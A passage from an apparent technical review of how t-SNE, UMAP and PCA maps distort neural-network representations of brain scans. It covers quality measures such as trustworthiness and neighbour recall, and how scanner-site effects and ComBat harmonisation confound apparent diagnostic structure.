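Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent and unlike the others. The PCA map kept most of the fraudulent ones apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also pulled distant points into groups, and tended to place them deep inside, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

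On a map of patients, someone with a rare disease or a large unexpected tumour could wrongly appear as a typical member of a common group. Faulty scans could be missed in the same way, which limits the use of maps for quality control. De Bodt and colleagues recommend maps for this purpose because suspicious clusters and outliers are immediately visible. Their advice is safest for errors that affect many scans, because those scans form their own group. For a single faulty scan, a PCA map or a list of each scan's distance to its nearest neighbour would be a better check.

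### Groups that ordinary maps miss

Yang and colleagues found five real data sets, with no added points, in which t-SNE failed to show clear groups. The sets ranged from 58,000 to 11 million samples and included readings from a space shuttle, radar measurements of forests and measurements of single cells. The team sorted each table of neighbour values by known group and found that the high values were concentrated within groups. But three of the t-SNE maps looked like a diamond of many small pieces, one was nearly a single ball, and one was a tangle.

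On the three smallest data sets, the researchers tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and changed how quickly similarity falls with distance on the map, but neither helped. Better optimisation programs usually reached a lower KL divergence, which should mean a better map, but the main groups still didn't appear. A different mapping method showed the groups clearly, even though its maps had a higher KL divergence. So the map with the lowest divergence doesn't necessarily show the groups best.

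Even a perplexity of 150 is only about a quarter of 1% of 58,000 samples, which may be why large groups broke into small pieces. Brain-scan studies usually have far fewer samples, so this particular failure may be less common in them.

UMAP can also split a group that is intact in the neighbour graph it builds. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a class whose members were all connected in the graph. On the map, points from another class appeared in the middle of it in one run but not in another with the same settings. The error came from how UMAP placed the points, so changing the network or distance measure would not have been the right remedy.

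### Why no flat map can keep every neighbour

A better algorithm could fix some of these faults, but a plane has too little room to keep every neighbour relation. Suppose two scans count as neighbours on the map if their dots are less than 1 cm apart. A scan can have many neighbours, but no more than five of them can all be non-neighbours of one another. With six, at least two would lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the central scan, so they would be less than 1 cm apart. If a nearly average scan has 20 neighbours in the representation, none of which are neighbours of each other, no flat map can show all of these relations correctly.

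Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turned this packing argument into a general limit. They describe the data as a neighbour graph, a list of which pairs are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is a distance *r* such that neighbours are always closer than *r* and other pairs are always at least *αr* apart. If *α* is 1, one can read the whole graph off the map. If *α* is smaller, the two kinds of distance may overlap. For nearly all possible graphs on *n* points, the required number of dimensions is at least

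log(*n*/4) / (2 log(8/*α*))

The formula measures dimension by the number of small balls needed to cover a large one, so it applies to curved spaces as well as flat ones. The number it gives grows with log *n*, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for data sets of every size.

The growth is slow, though. With *α* = 1, the formula gives less than 1 for 200 scans and about 2 for 16,000, so by itself it doesn't rule out a plane for studies of that size. The limit is much stricter in ordinary flat space, where recovering the whole graph takes at least *n*/15 − ¼ dimensions for nearly all graphs, or about 13 for 200 scans.

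The result for "nearly all graphs" may not apply to brain scans. Most possible graphs are essentially random, with about half of all pairs as neighbours, and graphs of brain scans are unlikely to look like that. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For most of these, the number of dimensions needed still grows almost as fast as log *n*.

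The limit holds even when the data has clear groups. Snoeck and colleagues considered random graphs in which pairs within a group are more likely to be neighbours than pairs from different groups. The required dimension still grows with log *n* unless nearly everyone in a group is a neighbour of everyone else in it. This is consistent with the guarantees for t-SNE, because a map can put every patient in the right group and still put the wrong patients next to one another.

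### The dispute over maps of single cells

Biologists widely use t-SNE and UMAP to map individual cells by their gene activity, but they disagree about whether the maps are useful. Chari and Pachter argued that they are not. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data, using a score that is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when they share no cells. The average score was consistently above 0.7, and a score of 0.7 means the lists share about 14 of the 30 cells. The maps also distorted larger relationships. When the researchers ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the correlation between the rankings on the map and in the gene data was 0.4 or less.

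They also tested a common use of maps, which is checking whether two batches of data are well mixed after a correction. The data came from cells of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. One version of the corrected data was well mixed but looked less so on the map, while another looked well mixed even though it contained completely unmixed populations. Brain researchers could make either mistake when they use a map to judge whether they have removed differences between scanning sites.

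In their most famous argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping the distances between them as accurate as it could. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps are counter-productive for exploring data, and that researchers should measure the property they care about in the original data or in a space with more dimensions.

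In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. The team therefore tested whether each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of the same type as that cell, and whether they were also its nearest neighbours in the gene data.

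| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA map and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Original nearest neighbours kept | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

The maps therefore lost most of each cell's exact neighbours but usually replaced them with cells of the same type. One would expect this from Snoeck and colleagues' distinction between groups and neighbours.

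One weakness was that the cell types had come from clustering the gene data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This answers the charge that the maps are as arbitrary as one drawn in the shape of an elephant. It also shows that the maps can display real groups, but because the simulated data contained such groups, the test doesn't show whether the maps avoid displaying false ones.

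Silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data, which is consistent with both sides of the argument. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide to cell type, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues' theorem offers an explanation less favorable to the maps, since exaggeration also produces higher scores on the map than in the data. The extra separation may make known cell types easier to see, but it will mislead readers who take it as a measure of how different the types are.

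Both sides accept that flat maps distort distances, that nobody should trust them blindly, and that quantitative analysis should not use their coordinates. They disagree about using them for exploration. Lause and colleagues would use a map to form hypotheses and then test them in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, take the same position in their review. They give the example of a map of research abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They also concede that the immediacy of a picture is a risk, because a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome.

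Many researchers use maps less cautiously. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, and found that misinterpretations were common. They also describe researchers who check that a map shows groups they already know about, then use the same map to look for new ones. Passing this check is little evidence that the new groups are real, because a method that shows strong, known groups correctly can still exaggerate weak ones or split a continuum into separate groups.

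Brain scans are also a harder case than cells. Cell types often differ strongly, and biologists can check a new group by looking for genes that are active only in that group. Many psychiatric and early neurological conditions have faint effects on a scan, and there may be no comparable test for a proposed subtype. The 90% success rate with cell types is therefore weak evidence of how well a map would group patients by diagnosis.

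## How can a map be compared with the representation behind it?

An analyst who cannot judge a brain volume by eye can still check a map by comparing the distances between scans in the map with the distances between the same scans in the representation, which takes only arithmetic. The analyst can separately check whether scans with the same diagnosis lie close together, using the representation alone.

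### Counting the neighbours a map keeps

The simplest measure is neighbour recall. *DREAMS* (2025), which presents a mapping method, defines it as the fraction of a point's *k* nearest neighbours in the original data that are still among its *k* nearest on the map, averaged over all points. If *A*ᵢ is the set of *k* scans nearest to scan *i* by representation, and *B*ᵢ is the set of *k* nearest on the map, then

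neighbour recall = (1 / *nk*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ|

where the bars count the scans that are in both sets. If a map placed 200 dots at random, it would keep about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the neighbours, or 5% for *k* = 10. A recall of 0.3 sounds poor but is six times better than that.

Some researchers instead use the Jaccard distance, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of scans in at least one of the two sets and subtracts the result from 1. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) uses it to score individual dots on t-SNE maps. If a scan keeps 5 of its 10 neighbours, its recall is 0.5, but the two sets together contain 15 scans, so its Jaccard distance is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67.

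Neighbour recall counts every lost neighbour equally, however far away the map places it. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, proposed two measures that account for the size of the error. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close only on the map, and continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close only in the representation.

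trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*ᵢⱼ − *k*), with *j* running over the false neighbours of *i*

continuity = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (*s*ᵢⱼ − *k*), with *j* running over the missing neighbours of *i*

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is scan *j*'s rank by distance from scan *i* in the representation, with 1 for the nearest, and *s*ᵢⱼ is its rank on the map. The factor in square brackets makes the worst possible score 0.

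Suppose a map shows six scans, *k* is 2, and only scan A has a wrong neighbour. A's true neighbours are B and C, but on the map they are B and E. In the representation, E is fourth nearest to A, so the error is 4 − 2 = 2. The factor is 2 / (12 × 5) = 1/30, and trustworthiness is 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. C is third nearest to A on the map, an error of 3 − 2 = 1, so continuity is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97. The map preserves 11 of the 12 true neighbours, so neighbour recall is about 0.92.

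Kaski and colleagues found that random neighbours get a trustworthiness score of about 0.5, not 0, so scores look better than they are. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) reports scores of 0.92 for t-SNE, 0.83 for UMAP and 0.82 for PCA. UMAP was about two-thirds of the way from random to perfect, and barely ahead of PCA. With 64 dimensions instead of two, PCA scored 0.9996, so nearly all the errors in its two-dimensional map came from flattening the data onto a plane.

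The formulas are also valid only when *k* is less than half the sample size. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic*, a paper on maps of labelled groups, uses neighbourhoods of about 8% and 75% of the data. At 75% the factor becomes negative, so the formula as printed would give a worse map a higher score.

Kaski and colleagues argued that trustworthiness matters more than continuity when exploring data, because a false neighbour misleads the reader, whereas a missing one only hides a possible discovery. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know which patients resemble one another. But continuity matters at least as much for a claim that patients fall into two subtypes, because that claim depends on a gap in the map, and a false gap separates true neighbours.

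An average can easily miss such a gap. If a map of 400 patients splits a continuum in two, and 20 patients beside the gap each lose five of their ten neighbours, average neighbour recall falls by only 0.025. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues similarly object that a single score cannot show where a map is good or bad. An analyst can instead colour each dot by its own score.

Analysts should also be careful when choosing a map by its score. *AutoManifold* (Susam, Kang and Mu, 2026) describes a system in which language models design new mapping algorithms and revise them to improve a measure the user selects. The resulting map may well be better, but its score on that measure is no longer an independent check of its quality.

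### Testing the diagnoses without a map

Classification should use the representation rather than the flat map, as de Bodt and colleagues advise. For a brain-scan network, the analyst can test scans from people left out of training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar scans. The vote must exclude other scans of the same person, because they would reveal the answer.

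Running the same classifier on the map shows how much the drawing changed the result. *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* (2025) compares the two accuracies with

log(accuracy on the map / accuracy in the original space)

If the classifier is right 75% of the time in the representation and 90% of the time on the map, the log ratio of map accuracy to representation accuracy is log 1.2, or about 0.18, and the map makes the diagnoses look better separated than they are. If it is right only 60% of the time on the map, the log ratio is about −0.22, and the map hides some of the separation. A log ratio of zero means only that the accuracies match, and both could be no better than guessing.

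The labels must not come from the map itself. De Bodt and colleagues coloured the dots on their UMAP map of Wikipedia paragraphs by clusters that a program had found on that same map, and they warn against using these clusters in later analysis. A classifier tested on the map would predict these labels very well, because they are based on where the dots are.

High accuracy can also arise by chance, especially in a small study. To estimate how often, the analyst keeps the representations fixed, repeatedly shuffles the diagnoses among the people, and recalculates the accuracy each time. If *b* of *m* shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the real diagnoses do, the p-value is (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1). If none of 999 shuffles reaches that accuracy, the p-value is 0.001.

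Shuffling is safer than assuming that guessing gives 50%. Suppose a study has 40 patients and 40 controls, and the analyst predicts each person's diagnosis from the other 79. Those 79 always include 39 people with the same diagnosis and 40 with the other one, so a majority vote among all 79 would be wrong every time. Votes among fewer people are less biased, and the shuffled results include this bias too.

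The shuffle has to match the design of the study. If people have several scans each, the analyst should give all of a person's scans the same shuffled diagnosis, or the test will treat repeat scans as independent evidence. A network trained on the diagnoses could memorise even random ones and group its training scans by them, and shuffling only after training would make this grouping look highly significant. The analyst must run the test on people left out of training, or retrain the network after each shuffle.

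A small p-value also doesn't mean the grouping is strong. With 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, an accuracy of 52% would be about four standard deviations above what guessing would give, but of almost no practical use.

Individual errors are harder to interpret than overall accuracy. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that when an item's label differs from most of its neighbours' labels, the mismatch does not show which label is right. A patient whose neighbours are mostly controls may have a mild form of the disease or a wrong diagnosis, or the network may have failed to detect the signs.

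### Clean maps with poor scores, and the reverse

Neighbour scores can be poor even when a map puts every scan in the right group. Suppose scans from 100 patients and 100 controls, one per person, form two separate groups in the representation. The map shows each group as a separate disc but places the scans at random within it. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the map predicts every diagnosis correctly, but with *k* = 10, neighbour recall is only about 0.10, and trustworthiness and continuity are both about 0.78. A reader could trust the separation between the diagnoses but not the arrangement within either disc, including any apparent gradient of severity.

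If a representation changes gradually, so that scans form an even band from healthy to severely ill, a faithful map has no gap and looks like a single group without colours. A nearest-neighbour classifier would still get most diagnoses right, with errors mainly where patients and controls meet.

A map can also preserve nearest neighbours well but lose a gradient. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue that had developed for up to 120 days. The t-SNE map split the cells into clusters and did not show their continuous development, which was clear with other methods. Across the four data sets in their review, however, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours overall. An analyst looking for a progression from health to disease should therefore also check whether the map preserves the order of larger distances, for instance by computing the rank correlation between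 distances on the map and in the representation.

### Faults of the graph and faults of the drawing

When an expected group is missing from a map, the scores described so far do not show which step lost it. t-SNE and UMAP first calculate which scans are neighbours, and how strongly, and then place the dots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* tests the first step separately, using the labels and the neighbour graph before the dots are placed.

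The method gives each scan two scores. Label precision is the share of the scan's total link weight that goes to scans with the same label. If a patient's links have a total weight of 3 to other patients and 1 to controls, the precision is 0.75. Label recall measures whether scans with the same label are connected. The strict version is the fraction of scans with the same label that the original scan links to directly. The lenient version leaves out of the count any scan that the original scan can reach through a chain of scans with the same label.

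Suppose there are five patients. A is linked to B and C, while D and E are linked only to each other. A's strict and lenient recall are both 2/4. If we add a link from A to D, A is directly linked to three of the other four patients, so its strict recall is 3/4. A can now also reach E through D, so its lenient recall is 1.

The researchers tried the scores on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, using t-SNE's neighbour probabilities at different perplexities.

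| Perplexity | Label precision | Lenient recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Very low |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a perplexity of 2, the map broke each cluster into many small pieces. At 68, it showed three clear clusters. At 149, most of the link weight connected points from different clusters, so a map based on those links could not be expected to keep the clusters apart.

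The results were less clear in a test on brain data, where no single t-SNE perplexity suited every bundle. The data set had 19,029 streamlines, the reconstructed paths of nerve fibres, from eight known bundles. At the default perplexity of 30, the map split bundles into several pieces. A search for the best balance of precision and lenient recall gave a perplexity of 606, but one bundle needed 1,331 before its streamlines were fully connected. At 4,609 that bundle was denser, but other bundles had moved much closer together.

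UMAP's default of 15 neighbours gave high precision but a recall near zero for the largest bundle. That bundle therefore appeared in pieces on the map because of a fault in the graph, and more neighbours might have helped. The class described earlier, which UMAP split in one run but not in another, was also one of these bundles. Its recall was high, so the researchers could tell that the drawing was at fault rather than the graph.

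The scores can also show that the labels don't form separate groups in the graph. In 735 recordings of six human activities, one activity had a precision of 97%. Two of the others were mixed together in the graph, as were the remaining three. A map that mixes the activities within these sets therefore matches the graph.

Using the labels to choose the perplexity, as the researchers did for the nerve fibres, is risky. If an analyst picks the setting that best connects patients to other patients, the diagnoses have helped to make the map, so groups by diagnosis are weaker evidence. The paper advises against tuning the graph to fit a structure that the analyst expects but the data may not have. With brain scans, it would be safer to choose the setting on one set of people and judge the map on another.

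### Finding breaks in a map

Drawing faults often occur where a map jumps, meaning that a small change in the data moves a dot a long way. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied these jumps by fixing every dot on a t-SNE map and calculating where one additional point would go. Their map showed 500 points from two overlapping clouds, and they moved the new point steadily from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its dot jumped from one group to the other, because t-SNE's loss has two low points far apart near the middle and the dot settles in one of them. A scan halfway between typical patients and typical controls can therefore look like a clear member of either group.

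Liu and colleagues turned this into a perturbation score for each dot. They change the dot's original data by a moderate amount, in the directions where the whole dataset varies most, and measure how far the dot moves. A high score suggests that the dot's place in a group is less certain than it looks. On a rolled-up sheet that t-SNE had torn in two, the high scores lay along the tear. Two earlier methods, EMBEDR and scDEED, test whether each dot keeps its neighbours better than chance. Both marked most of the sheet as unreliable and did not locate the tear.

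The team also tested whether the score could detect unfamiliar kinds of input. They took an image network trained on ten classes, such as deer and trucks, gave it new photographs of those classes along with photographs of textures, and mapped the representations. Some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In three such clusters, the perturbation score picked out the textures with an average AUC of 0.75, better than two standard methods for detecting unusual data, which scored 0.70 and 0.41. Even so, it would rank an ordinary image as more unusual than a texture a quarter of the time. The equivalent on a brain-scan map would be a person with a condition absent from the network's training data who appears among patients with a familiar one.

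Liu and colleagues' singularity score detects small false clusters. It measures how far a dot would move after a tiny change to its input. If high scores are scattered across the map, the perplexity is probably too low. For 421 mouse stem cells, the team used the score to choose a perplexity of 25, while scDEED's main rule gave 3, which left more false clusters. The map at 25 also preserved neighbourhoods better (0.56 against 0.50).

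Both of Liu and colleagues' scores assume that one point has little effect on the rest of the map. To test this, the team deleted points from data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, and the layout changed by only about 3% to 7%. But Bergam and colleagues found that adding one point at the average of the data could make two groups disappear. The assumption may therefore fail for the unusual scans that distort the map most, even if it holds for ordinary ones.

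*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that compares distances among originally close points before and after mapping, then lets users explore where the map has split a neighbourhood.

### Why a stable map can still be wrong

The most obvious way to test a map's reliability is to draw it again. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports this test for UMAP on 31 data sets, with up to 1,000 maps of each. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the maps to align them as closely as possible, then took the median position of each dot. They also drew ellipses around each dot's average position to show how much its position varied between maps. The inner ellipse covers about 39% of the positions and the outer one about 99%.

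On a brain-scan map, a large ellipse would mark a person whose position changes from run to run. The ellipse can mislead if the person's dot switches between two groups, because the centre of the ellipse may fall between them, where the dot never landed.

Some data sets gave very different maps from run to run. For one made of circles, even the number of visible clusters changed. By contrast, UMAP drew almost the same map every time for a single round cloud of random points in three dimensions, with no groups. The median of 1,000 maps was nearly identical to any one of them. Yet the map showed dense and sparse areas that were only noise.

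The runs probably agree because they all used the same points. UMAP's neighbour graph and starting positions both depend on those points, so any accidental clump in the sample is present from the start of every run. The runs differ only in the random choices made while drawing the map. Their agreement shows that those choices didn't matter, but a different sample of people could still give a different map.

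The researchers' remedy is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false structure with little effect on the quality scores. Larger changes made the maps worse at keeping close neighbours together but often better at showing the large-scale arrangement. DynamicViz, which Liu and colleagues also tested, redraws the map from random resamples of the data and measures how much each dot's distances to its neighbours vary.

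For brain scans, leaving out whole people is probably the better choice, because it is like recruiting a slightly different group and it keeps repeat scans together. But a pattern can pass this test and still have nothing to do with disease. If two sites produce different images, for example, the scans will keep grouping by site whichever people the analyst leaves out.

Neighbour recall, trustworthiness, continuity and the scores for breaks compare the map only with the activations behind it, so they don't measure what those activations represent. If a network's activations recorded only how each person's head was tilted, a map of them could still have a trustworthiness close to 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier and the shuffled labels also take people's diagnoses into account, but they cannot show whether the network identified the diagnosis from the brain or from something that happened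 to accompany the diagnosis.

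## Does the structure reflect the brain or the scanner?

A faithful map can show real groups that are not caused by disease. Suppose most patients come from one hospital, most controls come from another, and the two scanners produce slightly different images. The representations will then form two groups that largely match the diagnoses, and the map can pass every check described so far.

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the structure in two networks for functional scans is associated with the scanning site. Sergey Plis and Vince Calhoun worked on both this paper and the 2014 study of schizophrenia and Huntington disease.

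### Maps coloured by site

One of the networks, BrainLM, receives a signal from each of 424 brain regions and learned by filling in hidden parts of those signals. The other, SwiFT, receives the scan volumes in short stretches of time and learned by contrastive training. The team froze both networks and obtained one representation per person from each, averaging SwiFT's output over the whole scan. The scans came from three public datasets recorded while people lay at rest.

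| Collection | Diagnosis | People | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN | Schizophrenia | 321 | 7 |
| ADHD-200 | Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 760 | 9 |
| ABIDE I | Autism | 1,029 | 17 |

On PCA maps coloured by site, people from the same site clustered together in all three collections. In ADHD-200, KKI, the only site with a Philips scanner, stood apart. In FBIRN, the outlier was a site whose scanner recorded signals along a spiral path, while most of the others used straight lines. FBIRN's organisers had standardised the scanning protocol to keep such differences small.

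Differences in scanner model cannot explain every cluster. ADHD-200 counts three batches from Peking University as separate sites, although all three used identical scanners and settings. The third batch still formed the most distinct cluster. It had 42 boys with an average age of 13.2, whereas the first had 51 girls and 34 boys with an average age of 11.2. Tao and colleagues subtracted the effects of age and sex from the representations, but the clusters barely changed, so the cause may be something nobody recorded.

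The team also drew maps with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), after using PCA to reduce each representation to 20 numbers. LDA uses the site labels to find directions along which the site averages are far apart compared with the spread within each site. Because it uses those labels, clear site clusters are weaker evidence on an LDA map than on a PCA map. Like a probe, LDA can pick out a direction that accounts for a tiny part of the variation between people, whereas sites that separate on a PCA map must differ along the directions that vary most.

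### How much of the distance follows the site?

To put a number on the clusters, Tao and colleagues used permutational multivariate analysis of variance, or PERMANOVA. The test works on distances alone. For *N* scans in *a* groups, it first calculates two totals:

*T* = (sum of squared distances over all pairs of scans) / *N*

*W* = the same calculation within each group, using that group's size, added up over the groups

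*T* measures the overall spread, and *W* measures how much of it remains within the groups. The test statistic compares the two:

pseudo-*F* = [(*T* − *W*) / (*a* − 1)] / [*W* / (*N* − *a*)]

The statistic is around 1 when the labels are unrelated to the distances. Shuffling the labels gives a p-value, as it does for a classifier's accuracy.

Suppose two sites each scanned one patient and one control, and the network's representations of the scans lie on a line. Site A's patient is at 0 and its control at 1, while site B's patient is at 4 and its control at 5. The total sum of squares, *T*, is 17. When the scans are grouped by site, the within-group sum of squares, *W*, is 1 and the pseudo-*F* is 32. When they are grouped by diagnosis, *W* is 16 and the pseudo-*F* is 0.125. In this example, site explains about 94% of the variation and diagnosis about 6%.

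The table gives the pseudo-*F* values for both networks and for ordinary functional connectivity. The percentages are the share of *T* that each grouping accounts for, calculated here from the pseudo-*F* values and the numbers of people and groups. They make site and diagnosis easier to compare, because there are more sites than diagnoses.

| Collection | Input to the test | Site | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
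| FBIRN | BrainLM | 717 (93%) | 0.15 (under 0.1%) |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 6.8 (11%) | 8.2 (2.5%) |
| FBIRN | Functional connectivity | 1.7 (3.2%) | 12.5 (3.8%) |
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 524 (85%) | 26.4 (3.4%) |
| ADHD-200 | SwiFT | 132 (58%) | 6.5 (0.8%) |
| ADHD-200 | Functional connectivity | 29.7 (24%) | 11.8 (1.5%) |
| ABIDE I | BrainLM | 442 (87%) | 0.38 (under 0.1%) |
| ABIDE I | SwiFT | 109 (63%) | 0.41 (under 0.1%) |
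| ABIDE I | Functional connectivity | 5.1 (7.5%) | 3.9 (0.4%) |

For BrainLM, nearly all the distance between people follows the site. A map of its representations could hardly show anything else.

A high pseudo-*F* does not mean that every site is distinct, though. BrainLM's pseudo-*F* on FBIRN is the highest in the table, yet the best classifier identified the site of only 57% of people. The likely reason is that the site with the spiral recordings is very far from the other six, which can produce a huge pseudo-*F* even if those six are mixed together.

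### Predicting the site and the diagnosis

LDA can also serve as a classifier. On ADHD-200, an LDA classifier given BrainLM's representations correctly identified the site for 94.3% of people and the diagnosis for 66.7%. Always guessing the largest site would be right for 28% of people, so the site result is far better than guessing. But 64% of people are controls, so the diagnosis result is barely better than labelling everyone a control.

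Even that small advantage may come from the scanning site. Two of the nine sites scanned no patients, and at two others patients were the majority. Guessing the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be right for 509 of the 760 people, or 67.0%. BrainLM could therefore have reached its result without any information about ADHD. SwiFT did slightly better, at 71.1%.

In the other two collections, most sites scanned similar numbers of patients and controls, so this shortcut is much less useful. BrainLM scored between 48% and 57% on diagnosis there, close to guessing. Functional connectivity correctly predicted whether someone had schizophrenia for 71% to 74% of people, and it predicted the site less well than either network did. Tao and colleagues conclude that the networks amplify site differences. Training may not be the cause, because Rahbar found that untrained networks for structural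 scans predicted the site as well as trained ones.

### When every patient comes from one site

Tao and colleagues then deliberately made site and diagnosis coincide. They trained classifiers on SwiFT's representations of different subsets of people from two ADHD-200 sites, Peking 1 and KKI.

| People in the comparison | Classes to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone from Peking 1 | Patients and controls | 76.9% |
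| Everyone from KKI | Patients and controls | 72.0% |
| Everyone from both sites | Patients and controls | 60.8% |
| Controls from Peking 1, patients from KKI | Both site and diagnosis | 100% |
| Patients from Peking 1, controls from KKI | Both site and diagnosis | 100% |
| Controls from both sites | Sites | 100% |
| Patients from both sites | Sites | 100% |

When each site contributed both patients and controls, the classifier was less accurate than labeling everyone a control, which would be right for about 73% of these people. When each site contributed only one group, the same kind of classifier made no mistakes. A reader who saw only the second result would think SwiFT had found a perfect marker of ADHD.

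When the classifier compared controls with controls, it separated the two groups completely even though they did not differ in diagnosis, so it did not need any information about ADHD to reach 100%. The test groups were small (60.8% fits 31 correct answers out of 51), but the pattern was nearly the same in the other two collections and for BrainLM.

An even more direct test would be to train on Peking 1 controls and KKI patients, then test on Peking 1 patients and KKI controls. A classifier that relied on the disease would do well, while one that relied on the site would misclassify everyone.

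On a map, data like these would probably form two clean groups matching the diagnoses. Colouring the dots by site would not reveal the problem, because it would divide them into the same two groups.

### What ComBat corrects

Researchers often try to remove site differences by calculation, a step they call harmonisation. The most common method is ComBat, which geneticists first used for measurements of gene activity. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review, describes it as estimating one shift and one scaling factor for each site. For an activation *y* of one unit, the corrected value is

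(*y* − *α* − *βx* − *γ*) / *δ* + *α* + *βx*

Here *α* is the unit's overall average, *βx* is the expected effect of known properties such as age, *γ* is the site's shift, and *δ* is its scaling factor. If the average is 10 and the site adds 4 and doubles the spread, an activation of 16 becomes (16 − 10 − 4) / 2 + 10 = 11, ignoring the known properties. Estimates of *γ* and *δ* are unreliable for small sites, so ComBat pools information across units to make them more stable.

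Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to the representations and trained the classifiers again. The table shows the results for BrainLM on ADHD-200.

| Classifier | Site before | Site after | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Logistic regression | 93.9% | 27.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Nonlinear SVM | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

After the correction, the accuracy of the two linear classifiers fell to that of guessing the largest site every time. The nonlinear SVM still identified the site of 64% of people, and its accuracy for BrainLM rose from 51% to 54% on FBIRN and from 61% to 67% on ABIDE I.

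ComBat leaves such traces because it corrects each unit separately. Suppose two units rise and fall together at site A, with activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and move in opposite directions at site B, with (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each unit has the same average and spread at both sites, so ComBat has nothing to correct. No straight line separates the sites, but a classifier that multiplies the two activations can separate them perfectly. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* presents an extension called CovBat that also corrects site differences in how measurements vary together.

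An analyst who uses ComBat before drawing a map should check for remaining site differences with a nonlinear classifier. Even when a linear probe performs at chance level, a t-SNE or UMAP map can still show site clusters, because these methods place points according to their nearest neighbours and don't need a straight boundary between sites.

Removing site differences did not uncover a hidden disease signal either, since the diagnosis scores hardly changed. But it did change what the representations seemed to contain. Tao and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the strength of slow signal fluctuations in each brain region. On FBIRN, the probes for BrainLM explained 48% of the variance on average before ComBat and 5% afterwards, so most of this apparent information about brain activity came from differences between sites. On ABIDE I, the drop was smaller, from 80% to 51%.

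ComBat also cannot help when site and diagnosis coincide completely. Suppose a unit averages 5 at the hospital that scanned all the controls and 8 at the one that scanned all the patients. The difference of 3 could come from the scanner, the disease, or a mix of both. If the analyst leaves diagnosis out of ComBat's list of known properties, the method subtracts the whole difference, including any effect of the disease. If the analyst includes it, the data still can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

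### Separating equipment from recruitment

Two sites with identical scanners can still produce different representations if they scan different kinds of people, so researchers usually adjust for age, sex and diagnosis. When Rahbar did this for structural scans from six sites, site prediction in the deep layers kept at least 95% of its strength. That rules out a large role for those three properties, but sites may also differ in how much people move in the scanner, how ill their patients are, or what medication they take, and analysts can adjust for these differences only if they were recorded.

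Scanning the same people at every site avoids this limitation, because both their recorded and unrecorded properties are then the same at each site. Suppose a measurement averages 0.30 among site A's own volunteers and 0.45 among site B's. If a group scanned at both sites averages 0.35 at A and 0.45 at B, the equipment accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 difference. The remaining 0.05 must come from differences between the people each site recruited.

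Yamashita and colleagues applied this logic to 35,778 connections between brain regions. They modelled each volunteer's or patient's connectivity as the sum of an overall average, a measurement shift and a recruitment shift for the site, a disorder effect and noise. For the nine travelling men, they replaced the recruitment shift and disorder effect with a term for each man. The measurement shifts appear in both models, so fitting the models together separated them from the recruitment shifts.

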